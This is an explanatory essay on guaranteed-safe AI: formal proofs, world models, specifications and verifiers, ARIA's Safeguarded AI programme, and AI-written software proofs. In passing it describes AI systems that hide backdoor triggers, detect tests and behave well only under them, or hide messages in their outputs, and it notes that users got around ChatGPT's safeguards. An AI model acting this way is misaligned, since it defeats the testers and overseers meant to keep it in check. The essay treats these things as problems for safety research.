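The proposal relies on the fact that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. For example, someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 may have to try 23 primes, from 2 upward, before reaching 89. Checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication, whoever supplied it. If someone dishonestly offered 83 × 104, multiplying would give 8,632 and show that the answer was wrong.

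A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. If there are ten possible moves at every line, a search for a 30-line proof has $10^{30}$ candidates, but a checker only has to go through the proof's 30 lines. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker that is only 300 lines of Python and can handle proofs from all of mainstream mathematics. They also expect AI to make the search easier by dividing a proof into parts, since two separate 15-line proofs have only $2 \times 10^{15}$ candidates in total.

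An untrusted AI can therefore do the searching. People write the specification, with AI helping them notice omissions. The AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A checker that the AI did not write then accepts or rejects the result. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code. George Necula proposed it in a 1998 thesis for much simpler properties than the safety of an AGI.

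Tegmark and Omohundro expected most of the powerful programs people ended up running to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which look too messy inside to verify. A network would learn how to do a task, and an AI would then rewrite what the network had learned as code. They expected no loss of performance because they thought networks were better than other programs at learning, but not at running what they had learned. This conversion to code is the most speculative step in the plan. They conceded that a system able to write out all its own knowledge as code might already have to be an AGI, which could be too late. As an alternative, they proposed that a second AI extract the knowledge by studying the network's inner workings.

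They also wanted chips that would run only code with a valid proof, and similar controls on other equipment. If terrorists wanted to design and release a virus, the AI would not produce a design without a proof that it was harmless to people, the DNA synthesiser would not make it and the drones would not spread it. If every maker of powerful chips had to follow the same rule, rivals would have nothing to run an unproved system on, which would also answer the competition objection. But somebody would first have to get every chipmaker to comply.

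### Whether proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AGI in their paper's subtitle. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Even the largest computer has a finite number of states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find it.

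A system can have a weakness that nobody will ever find. Suppose a door opens to a secret key of 256 random bits. A stranger might guess the key, so nobody can prove that the door never opens to a stranger. But it is easy to prove that the chance of guessing it in one try is about one in $10^{77}$. In practice, a proved limit on the probability of harm can be as good as a proof that harm is impossible. A larger group of researchers soon proposed a framework that allows for such limits.

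### Why tests are not enough

At the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, Dalrymple and Tegmark compared plans with the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and all four recognised how similar their ideas were. This led to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose 17 authors included Omohundro. The paper gave the family of designs a name and a common definition.

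AI companies mostly look for unsafe behaviour by testing a model, then fix what they find. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A developer could also hide a trigger in a model that testers have practically no chance of finding. A deceptive model might detect features that occur only in tests and behave well when they are present.

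Testing also requires many more trials when the acceptable failure rate is low. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million uses without a failure. Even then, the result holds only for similar conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely, after which human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

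Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. This is good evidence that theory can achieve what trial and error can't, but weaker evidence for the value of proofs, because engineers got most of the improvement from calculations with safety margins.

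### The three components

Besides the AI itself, a guaranteed-safe system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes the effects of anything the AI might do. The specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a checkable proof or a quantified bound that the AI meets the specification within the world model. Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture fits this description, as does Bengio's plan, which relies more on estimated probabilities than on formal proof.

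In the paper's formal definition, $\pi$ is the AI's policy and $m$ is the world model, which may be a credal set. The specification $\psi$ gives every policy a number between 0 and 1, such as its highest probability of causing harm. The verifier $V_\psi$ calculates or estimates that number, perhaps as a range, and the system qualifies if the result is within a permitted set. With a limit of one in a million, the condition is

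$$V_\psi(\pi, m) \subseteq [0,\ 0.000001]$$

The specification should reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and should overestimate the dangers where it can't be exact. The AI itself can remain a black box.

Designers can build each component more or less rigorously, so Dalrymple and colleagues define a separate scale of levels for each. A higher level would provide more safety if it worked, but may be much harder to achieve.

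| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantified result |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models that people can test against scientists' own | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
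| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Random variations on test templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are faithful to the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks recognising some concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the AI's responses |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Rules that AI composes from parts people have audited | Attacks that also use the AI's internal states |
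| 6 | | Hand-written rules for safety in general | Tests that would cover every input if they ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where trouble is likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

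A system can mix levels, for instance by modelling its own sensors rigorously and the people around it more loosely. For strong guarantees, the paper calls for a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, however long, because people need to understand only the short program that checks it.

The definition of a guarantee covers more than a proof that the system will always meet the specification. It also covers a proved upper limit on the chance that the system won't, and an estimate that would become correct if the computer ran for long enough. Such an estimate is much less useful on the day of release, because after a week of calculation people may still not know how far it is from the truth.

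### A DNA order

One of the paper's eight examples concerns DNA synthesis, which helps people make medicines but could also help them make a virus. An order might go like this:

1. An AI designs a sequence for a new treatment. Nobody has to trust the AI or know how it found the design.
2. The specification requires the laboratory to reject any sequence that someone could use to make pathogens or toxic chemicals, and to accept useful ones.
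3. The world model relates molecular structures to disease. It gives a range for the risk from each sequence, which is wider where biologists know less.
4. The verifier compares the top of that range with the permitted limit.
5. The synthesiser makes the sequence only if it passes, so the verifier acts as a gatekeeper.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is 1 in a million. A sequence whose risk is between zero and 0.2 in a million passes. One whose risk is between zero and 30 in a million fails, although it may be harmless. The laboratory loses some useful products because biologists can't estimate their risk more precisely.

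### What the guarantee covers

The proof in this example says only that the sequence is safe if the model of disease is right and the specification lists the right harms. Let $\delta$ be the proved limit on the chance of harm, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that the model or the specification is wrong in a way that matters. If both are right, harm has a probability of at most $\delta$. If either is wrong, the proof sets no limit and harm might be certain. So

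$$P(\text{harm}) \le \delta + \varepsilon$$

With a proved limit of one in a million and a 1% chance of error, the total risk is at most 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001, about ten thousand times the proved limit. Proving a limit of one in a billion would hardly change the total, but reducing the chance of error to 0.1% would cut it almost tenfold. The total is an upper limit because many errors do no harm. Even if only one error in fifty led to disaster, though, the risk would be around 0.02%, which is 200 times the proved limit.

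Dalrymple and colleagues give a version of this calculation for a system that acts in steps. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that is provably safe for $n$ steps in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With a 1% chance of error per step, this lower bound is 93% for seven steps and 37% for a hundred. They suggest releasing an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before the next period. That makes each proof easier, but it lowers the long-run risk only if people also use what they learn in each period to correct the model.

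No proof can supply $\varepsilon$, so people have to estimate it. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, for instance, a program accesses a memory chip in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows. Even a correct proof about software on that chip can fail to protect anyone, because it holds only if the memory keeps what the program stores. Critics of the Open Agency Architecture also pointed out that a powerful planner makes errors in the model more likely to matter.

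The paper's main remedy is to monitor the system while it runs and hand control to a simple backup if events contradict the model. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, described one such arrangement in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), in which an advanced program flies a drone near a wall. The gatekeeper only has to check that, after the next two moves, the backup could still steer the drone away, so it doesn't need a proof that the whole flight is safe. If the check fails, the backup takes over at once. A commenter under Ammann's article approved of such monitoring but thought it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Monitoring would still be useful because, in the sum, the proof limits $\delta$, while monitoring can reduce the harm from mistakes in the model.

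### Proofs about the physical world

Andrew Dickson, who published the most detailed critique in 2024, argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal methods to check software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that the program had no internal bugs, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed only around 20% of the risk to software. Dickson accepted the use of formal models to estimate failure rates, but thought the field was promising rates of zero.

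Agustín Martínez Suñé correctly replied that the 2024 paper doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, since a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. Dickson's complaint applies better to the earlier paper, in which Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of making sure that an AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

Ammann answered that a model doesn't have to be exact to support a guarantee. For example, someone can correctly predict that a machine will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact temperature. Ammann wants world models that are "sound overapproximations", which include everything that might happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. Such a model doesn't require the complete measurements of starting conditions that Dickson had thought impossible to get.

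Sound models are hard to make useful. A prediction that the machine will stay below a million degrees is sound, but too loose to help anyone run a factory. The sceptic who commented on monitoring called it "risible" to claim that sound and useful approximations are feasible. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot learned in that simulation to beat most human players. The rough model was good enough to train a skilled robot, but Ammann notes that it has no proven limit on its error, so the example does not show that such a model can support a guarantee.

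Yudkowsky and Soares are known for much stronger warnings about AI than Dickson's, but they agree with him on this point. On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer no to the question "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?" They argue that a proof about an AI's behaviour in the real world is probably impossible even in principle, since we might be wrong about how the world works. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that we might be wrong, but argue that every plan for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage because outsiders can then challenge the assumptions, though writing them down doesn't make them any more likely to be true.

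Dickson also asked how a customer could know that a machine is the one its proof describes, with no hidden defects or back doors. Ammann would use cryptographic authentication and hardware that detects tampering. This could work for a chip with a known maker, but customers would have to trust the maker.

### Modelling bodies and minds

Dickson thought the DNA example was far beyond present science. He argued that predicting precisely what a new virus will do would require a model to simulate it inside a whole human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, agreed in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

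Ammann replied that nobody needs to predict the whole illness. To infect someone, a virus has to get into a cell. The model could therefore check whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. If none would, the virus can't infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells.

This is a much smaller calculation, and it shows that Dickson overstated how much a model has to include. But it covers only one way DNA can be dangerous. A sequence might encode a toxin, or do harm after someone inserts it into a cell by other means. Even for viruses, the test depends on a complete list of the relevant human proteins and an accurate model of how they bind. Ammann wanted to add a store of antibodies against each suspicious protein, so that laboratories could safely make more sequences, but accepted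 that the whole scheme was too hard for current technology.

People are harder to model than cells. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should list a range of possible human behaviours rather than try to predict what a person will do. The verifier must then show that the AI is safe for every behaviour on the list. A proof that a self-driving car is safe doesn't cover pedestrians who throw themselves in front of it unless the list includes them, but if it does, the car can hardly drive at all.

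The problem is worst for an AI that talks to people, since a sufficiently clever message might lead a person to do almost anything. A commenter under Ammann's article asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The commenter also asked how much of the economy would be included if AI were confined to tasks with formal proofs, for which the article gives no figure. Ammann doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, or any problem that depends on what particular individuals do. The better candidates are power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists already understand well.

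Ammann also proposed demanding a proof that an AI's answer is the *only* correct one, to stop the AI from hiding messages in its work. The AI can then choose only between giving that answer and giving none, which is one bit of information. This works for a question like the prime factors of 8,633. But most engineering problems have many good answers, and an AI that can choose among 1,024 acceptable designs could hide a ten-bit message in its choice. Ammann would accept a limit on the number of bits in such cases.

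### What the specification leaves out

One supporter of proof-carrying code thought Omohundro was conflating two tasks. A programmer can specify what a program should do and prove that it does so, even under attack. But to prove that the program can't harm anything else, the programmer would need to know every way the rest of the world can break. The supporter imagined a program whose innocent requests to an internet database happen to trigger an undiscovered bug, which no specification could have mentioned.

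This is a strong objection to any promise of general safety, and it is even stronger for biology. It matters less when the specification has a narrow purpose. Ammann stressed that designers need only state which conditions a particular system must avoid, and can use AI to look for bad outcomes that the specification permits. Dalrymple and colleagues also want every specification to be one that the AI can satisfy completely, so that at some point it has nothing more to gain. But they warn that a simple measure of harm may stop matching real harm once a capable AI plans around it, so even a narrow specification has to be very accurate.

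The paper offers a definition of harm as a starting point. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default, and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a patient ends up at 0.6 on a scale of wellbeing after taking a drug, and another drug would have led to 0.8. If the default is 0.7, the first drug harmed the patient, but if the default is 0.5, it didn't. The definition is precise, but most of the moral judgement goes into choosing the default. The paper calls applying the definition to a complex world "to put it mildly, a challenge".

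### Whether verified systems can compete

Some people doubted that verifying a powerful AI was possible even in theory. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI will never do anything unsafe, because no program can correctly judge every other program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, noted that many press reports took this to rule out complex AI without unintended consequences, which would undermine the established field of formal verification. Omohundro answered this kind of argument by saying that engineers don't need a method that works for every program. They can choose to build programs they can verify, and a checker can reject the rest.

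The practical problem is more serious. One way to put limits on what a program does is interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Take the function $f(x) = x - x$, where $x$ is between 0 and 1. The true result is always 0. The simplest method treats the two copies of $x$ as unrelated, so it combines the smallest first value with the largest second value, and the reverse:

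$$[0,1] - [0,1] = [0-1,\ 1-0] = [-1,\ 1]$$

The answer is sound but far too wide. A large neural network performs billions of such steps, and the ranges can grow until they are useless. Better methods keep track of how values depend on one another, but a critic replied in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) that the calculation then soon becomes too long. Instead of verifying the large network, Omohundro would require it to write a simpler program for the task, with a proof, and would keep it away from dangerous work if it couldn't.

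The critic thought that this rule would make AI "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it applied to every dangerous use. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed verified software but denied that it could replace generally capable AI, partly because general AI would outcompete it. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the cost falls over time, because a company can reuse the same world model and specification but has to repeat its tests for every new AI. That is plausible for a power grid, which changes slowly. Reuse doesn't help with tasks that nobody can specify, which include much of what people now pay general AI systems to do.

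A better reply is that proofs could make it easier to agree on limits. Rival companies or countries could check each other's compliance without having to trust each other or reveal much about their systems. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nuclear treaties have depended on this kind of checking. Such checks would remove one obstacle to an agreement, but the rivals would still have to want an agreement.

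### Software and locks

Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, another author of the 2024 paper, conceded that few programmers use formal proofs, because writing them takes unusual mathematical skill. They expected AI to provide that skill within about two years, and advised people to prepare specifications and models for it to work with. They also thought governments would urgently want secure infrastructure after the first AI-powered attack on a power grid or a bank. In their most hopeful scenario, which has not happened, AI would start replacing the world's software with verified versions in 2025, and security holes would rapidly disappear.

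Their forecast about AI's ability to write proofs has been more accurate. In a talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI's success rate at verifying programs rose from 68% to 96% in a year. Writing a program together with its proof is harder. AI did this for 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but for only 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark's group was using this method to produce a verified version of the messaging app Signal. Ammann's critics tended to like this part of the programme, and one thought it worth keeping even if the rest failed.

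Dickson had predicted that AI would help with proofs well before it helped with models of the physical world. One project that Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it, would test this on a small scale. Omohundro suggested separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that a burglar could learn nothing by probing. Readers soon raised the problem of specification, asking whether an electronic device in the shape of a key would count as a pick.

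Hatfield-Dodds supported the research but had declined to co-author the 2024 paper because it seemed too enthusiastic about formal verification and too dismissive of other methods. In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 that the lock would fail. To win, the other side needs a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026, and the lock must then survive expert attempts to pick it during 2027. About six months after the bet, the person who had accepted it put their own chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started.

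## Safeguarded AI: the attempt to build it

No one had yet started work on the lock, but a much larger attempt to build guaranteed-safe AI was already under way. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research with British public money, had made Dalrymple a programme director. In February 2024 he published the plan for Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, gives its budget as £59m. Work began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

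The plan keeps the world model, specification and verifier, along with much of Dalrymple's 2022 architecture, but on a smaller scale. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) asked for a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. The AI system would have to beat existing methods on performance and robustness, in an application that would be worth billions of pounds if fully deployed.

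### The claims Dalrymple wanted to refute

He organised the programme around objections he kept hearing, and gave each part of it one objection to answer.

| Part of the programme | Objection | Planned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | Software that lets power engineers or epidemiologists write models and specifications without being mathematicians, and that checks proofs |
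| Machine learning | Training an AI to meet such a specification would never pay | A controller for a complex system, tested in simulation, with a proved limit on its risk and better results than uncertified ones |
| Applications | People would use mainstream AI anyway | An organisation that runs such a system in its daily work |

Dalrymple also hoped that the demonstrations would persuade the world's AI developers to use their most powerful systems only inside arrangements with quantified guarantees. Using a simplified game-theory model, he argued that rivals could all have reason to accept this if it made the world safe from rogue AI in under 15 years and if, in the meantime, the restricted systems earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could earn. The model shows that such an agreement could hold, because nobody would gain by breaking it alone, but not that rivals would ever reach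 one.

### A power grid, step by step

Dalrymple wanted early applications to be ones that scientists already understand, where the difficulty is mainly that "there's just a lot of moving parts". Grids fit this well. An AI that decides from minute to minute which generators and batteries supply how much power would go through roughly these stages:

1. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid. AI assistants extract figures from spreadsheets and papers and propose changes, and people review every change.
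2. The people whom the grid affects discuss what risks they will accept, and AI helps to turn their answer into a formal specification.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a neural network to control the grid inside the model. If the verifier finds a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, that situation goes back into the training.
4. Another AI searches for a proof certificate, which is enough evidence for a simple, trusted program to check that the controller meets the specification.
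5. If the certificate passes and people judge that the benefits exceed the risks, the operator installs the controller. Monitoring software watches for data that contradict the model, and a backup controller can take over.

Dalrymple calls the whole workflow a gatekeeper. He would keep the AI that helps write models at roughly human ability, because people have to follow what it does. The controller and the AI that searches for proofs could be far more capable than any person.

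His sample specification, slightly simplified, is

$$P_\omega\big(\exists v:\ H_{\text{AI}}(v,\omega)\ \wedge\ \neg H_{0}(v,\omega)\big) < 10^{-4}$$

Here $\omega$ is one possible outcome of everything unknown, including the weather, equipment faults and demand. $H_{\text{AI}}(v,\omega)$ means that person $v$ comes to harm with the AI in charge, and $H_0(v,\omega)$ means that the same person comes to harm if the AI does nothing. The chance that anyone suffers harm they would otherwise have escaped must be below 1 in 10,000.

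If a storm would have cut off a hospital either way, the rule does not count that harm against the AI. If the AI's choices harm one person in 2 out of 10,000 possible futures, the AI fails, even if it rescues somebody else in 500 of them. The rule also depends heavily on what "doing nothing" means. If it means that nobody balances the grid, nearly everyone comes to harm without the AI, and almost any controller passes. The specification makes sense only if the comparison assumes that the present operators keep running the grid, and someone then has to model them too.

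One kind of certificate uses a function $B$ that gives every state of the system a danger score. The score must never be negative, must be at least 1 in any forbidden state, and must have an expected value that never rises from one step to the next under the controller. If these conditions hold, the chance of *ever* reaching a forbidden state is at most the score of the starting state.

For a toy example, suppose that a district loses power when its battery reserve runs out. Each minute the reserve rises by one unit with probability 0.9 and falls by one unit with probability 0.1. With $k$ units in reserve, the function $B(k) = (1/9)^k$ qualifies, because its expected value after a minute is

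$$0.9\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^{k+1} + 0.1\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^{k-1} = (0.1 + 0.9)\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^{k} = B(k)$$

With five units at the start, the chance of a blackout is at most 1 in 59,049, which is within the limit. With four, the bound is 1 in 6,561, which is above the limit. Finding such a function for a real grid controlled by a neural network could be extremely hard, so the plan leaves that search to AI.

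The certificate's guarantee still depends on the model being accurate. If the reserve really falls with probability 0.2, the algebra is correct, but the chance of a blackout starting from five units is $(0.2/0.8)^5$, or about 1 in 1,000, which is nearly ten times the limit.

### What ARIA funded and what it dropped

ARIA started with the mathematics. Its *Safeguarded AI*, in a version from June 2026, lists 22 theory projects meant to produce together a common language for models, specifications, controllers and proofs. Many of them use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. The 22 included a project by Kosoy, whose theory of uncertainty Dalrymple had wanted to use in 2022. The awards were small by the standards of AI research. The University of Oxford received £682,000, £234,000 and £85,000 for three of the projects. By August 2026, a later version marked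 seven projects as closed, including Kosoy's, and 15 as active.

ARIA offered £14.2m to three to six teams for software to apply the theory, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice *ARIA* (2025). ARIA (2024) had also set aside £5.4m for ten teams to prepare applications, with another £8.4m to follow about a year later. The rest of the plan changed considerably.

| Part | Plan | Late 2026 |
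|---|---|---|
| Theory | One mathematical language for models, specifications and proofs | 15 projects active and 7 closed in August |
| Platform and interfaces | £14.2m | ARIA widened the aims and moved another £18m into tooling |
| Machine learning | £18m for one non-profit organisation, from early 2026 to the end of 2027 | ARIA cancelled it in 2025 |
| Applications, preparation | £5.4m | Projects continue to their scheduled end |
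| Applications, next phase | £8.4m | ARIA cancelled it by May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Not among the planned applications | £22m for eight projects |

More than a third of the budget now goes to a field that was not on Dalrymple's long list of candidates in 2024. ARIA cancelled the planned work that most directly addressed two of his three objections: that such systems would not be profitable and that nobody would use them.

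### Why the plan changed

Dalrymple explained the first cancellation in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025. Every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the skills the £18m team would have developed were going to appear in general-purpose models anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues that he would more likely than not reject all the applicants. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, and quickly agreed.

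The change reversed some of his earlier caution. In 2024 he wanted the machine-learning work done in a secure organisation, with a board to decide what it could publish, because a method for making AI obey any specification would also help people with bad specifications. By late 2025 he expected commercial AI companies to develop the skills, and he hoped they would train their models on the programme's open-source tools. He argued that a proof checker makes a good training signal because it is much harder to fake a program that has to be correct in every case than one that has to pass a set of tests. He was right about this, and relying on companies saves ARIA a lot of money, but it leaves no dedicated board to decide who gets the result.

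ARIA's reason for dropping the next phase of applications is more fundamental. The applications were supposed to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than giving everyone access to a general-purpose chat model, which was worth doing while developers might still decide to keep dangerous models off the open market. ARIA now says AI progress has "falsified" that hypothesis. This is a version of the competition objection, because companies released general-purpose models before anyone had built the safer alternative.

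Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director in 2026, and he became its technical adviser. Dalrymple had first wanted to put a check between powerful AI and the world. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judged that international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely to come in time. The programme now mostly tries to make society more resilient by strengthening the things that powerful AI might attack.

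Dalrymple changed his mind about how fast AI would improve, whether the programme needed its own AI models, and where to begin, though according to ARIA he remained convinced of the overall vision. By November 2025 his favourite first target was a formally verified firewall for power stations, water systems and air traffic control, whose equipment now communicates over the internet instead of through dedicated wires. He said he preferred software because its developers find out much sooner whether something works.

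### The grid and the medicine cabinet

One of the application projects, SAGEflex, concerns the electricity grid. Thomas Morstyn and Jakob Foerster at Oxford are studying how AI agents could coordinate large numbers of small devices, such as home batteries and electric car chargers. They use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many agents learn together by trial and error. The University of Oxford (2025) says the goal is to give grid operators the confidence to adopt such agents, which could make more use of cheap, clean power and lower people's bills.

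PSAL Oxford's project page, *ARIA SAGEflex*, describes a plan to create a series of test problems of increasing size and difficulty, then build a software platform for training and comparing agents on them, and finally extend the platform to the gatekeeper workflow. The group's main result so far is GradMAP, a 2026 method for training agents to coordinate many devices while accounting for uncertainty and for what the network can carry. The group also studied how AI data centres could help keep the grid's frequency steady. GradMAP is relevant to the training stage of Dalrymple's workflow, but agents trained to allow for the network's limits may still break them in rare conditions. Ruling that out requires a certificate as well as good training.

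Another project, run by the start-up HASH, deals with the supply of medicines. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes they described, and picked out the most promising uses for AI. It is now working with companies to build and test systems. The interviews show how much work goes into a world model before anyone can prove anything about it, even for an industry that keeps detailed records.

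Both projects belong to the preparatory phase. In 2024 Dalrymple expected two to four teams to move on to full applications, but ARIA later cancelled the funding call that would have paid for the physical applications. It was considering extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress. The revised plan still names the grid as a possible demonstration, but the project has lost the main funding for its original aim of testing whether a guaranteed controller can outperform the methods grid operators already use.

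### Proofs become cheap

Dalrymple's plan always assumed that AI would take over the slow, expert work of finding proofs. Few people could have called that realistic, given how slowly humans had written them. SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, in which Ammann invited teams to apply for the cybersecurity money, recalls that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or under 350 lines per person per year. The result was worth having, because verified software of this kind later withstood expert attackers in a project run by the American defence research agency DARPA, where it controlled a crewed helicopter and other machines. But verifying ordinary software this way would have taken too much labour.

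Tegmark's figures showed that by 2025 AI could write some verified programs. Early in 2026 a team used general-purpose AI with no special training in proof to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in the proof language Lean. The AI also helped prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

The biggest advance came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reported that Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, and took the libraries from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. OSS-Fuzz tests programs by feeding them vast numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes.

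The researchers converted these tests automatically into formal specifications. A fuzz test checks that the program survives the inputs tried, whereas the specification requires it to survive every input of up to 64 megabytes. Such an input can contain more than 500 million bits, so testing could never cover all the possibilities. Claude then wrote the proofs, which the proof checker Rocq could verify. The proofs are about the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

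OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the technical details. The proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of these bugs, in libexpat, a library for reading structured files, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. Google DeepMind has since announced AlphaProof Code, its own system for proofs about machine code. TWiT.tv's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026), a podcast summary, called it a turning point for software reliability.

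Nobody will ever need to read the 180 million lines of proof, because a small program checks them, as Dalrymple, Tegmark and Omohundro had all proposed. Their assumption that proofs would become easy to produce now has strong support for software. The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look somewhat better than it is, because the seL4 proofs show that the system does what its designers specified, while most of Claude's show only that a program doesn't fail in certain ways. Even so, 123 libraries in one project is far beyond what human experts could have attempted.

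The support doesn't yet extend to the grid controller. Ammann warns in her revised plan that finding an exact proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be practical. Ordinary code runs in discrete steps, but voltages and loads change continuously, and a trained controller has no tidy structure for a proof to follow. She hopes instead to train neural networks to produce certificates like the danger score above.

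### Writing the model and the specification

Anthropic's researchers could produce specifications automatically because almost everyone agrees that a library shouldn't crash or corrupt memory, whatever it is for. No comparable test suite exists for what a power grid must provide to its customers. The zlib proofs had to establish more than the absence of crashes, but people had already written down exactly what the format requires. These successes therefore provide little evidence about whether people can write a specification for something they have never defined precisely.

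There is better evidence that AI can help write models. The security company Trail of Bits had to review a new virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer) for which hardly any tools existed. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how AI agents spent six months building tools for the review, including a Lean model of how the machine executes programs. The work on the model produced 95 machine-checked proofs covering a large part of the machine's core library. The agents' tools also helped find serious flaws, one of which would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' money.

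Here AI helped with the world model as well as the proofs, as Dalrymple's first stage requires. But the world being modeled was itself a program, so engineers can run the same instructions on the model and the machine to find where they differ. An engineer who models a power grid, by contrast, has to estimate how often equipment fails and how customers behave, and can't repeat last winter with a different controller to see whether the model was right.

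Ammann wrote in the letter that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard", and in the plan that people will have to put more and more of their trust in those specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. For subjects such as epidemics and the climate, she suggests checking models for consistency instead of correctness. That is sensible, since nobody can prove an epidemic model correct, but a consistent model can still have the wrong infection rate. She also lists as an open question how far AI agents will remain reliable and steerable, because the programme's gains depend on it.

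The cybersecurity projects will test a small part of this. ARIA planned for teams to work in eight-week sprints, with independent experts attacking the software after each one. If the experts break into a component whose proof is sound, they will have found something the specification or the model left out, and the team can correct it before the next sprint. Teams could apply until July 2026, so these projects have had only a few months. Their targets include the code in Android phones and software for containing AI agents. A grid operator couldn't use the same method on a live network, because any successful attack might cause a blackout.

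## Scientist AI and the return to systems without goals

Ammann's plan for Safeguarded AI leaves much of the modelling and proving to AI agents, and nobody knows how far they will stay reliable. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI, wanted to get useful work from a system with no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system Scientist AI and models it on an idealised scientist who tries to understand the world and has no stake in how things turn out.

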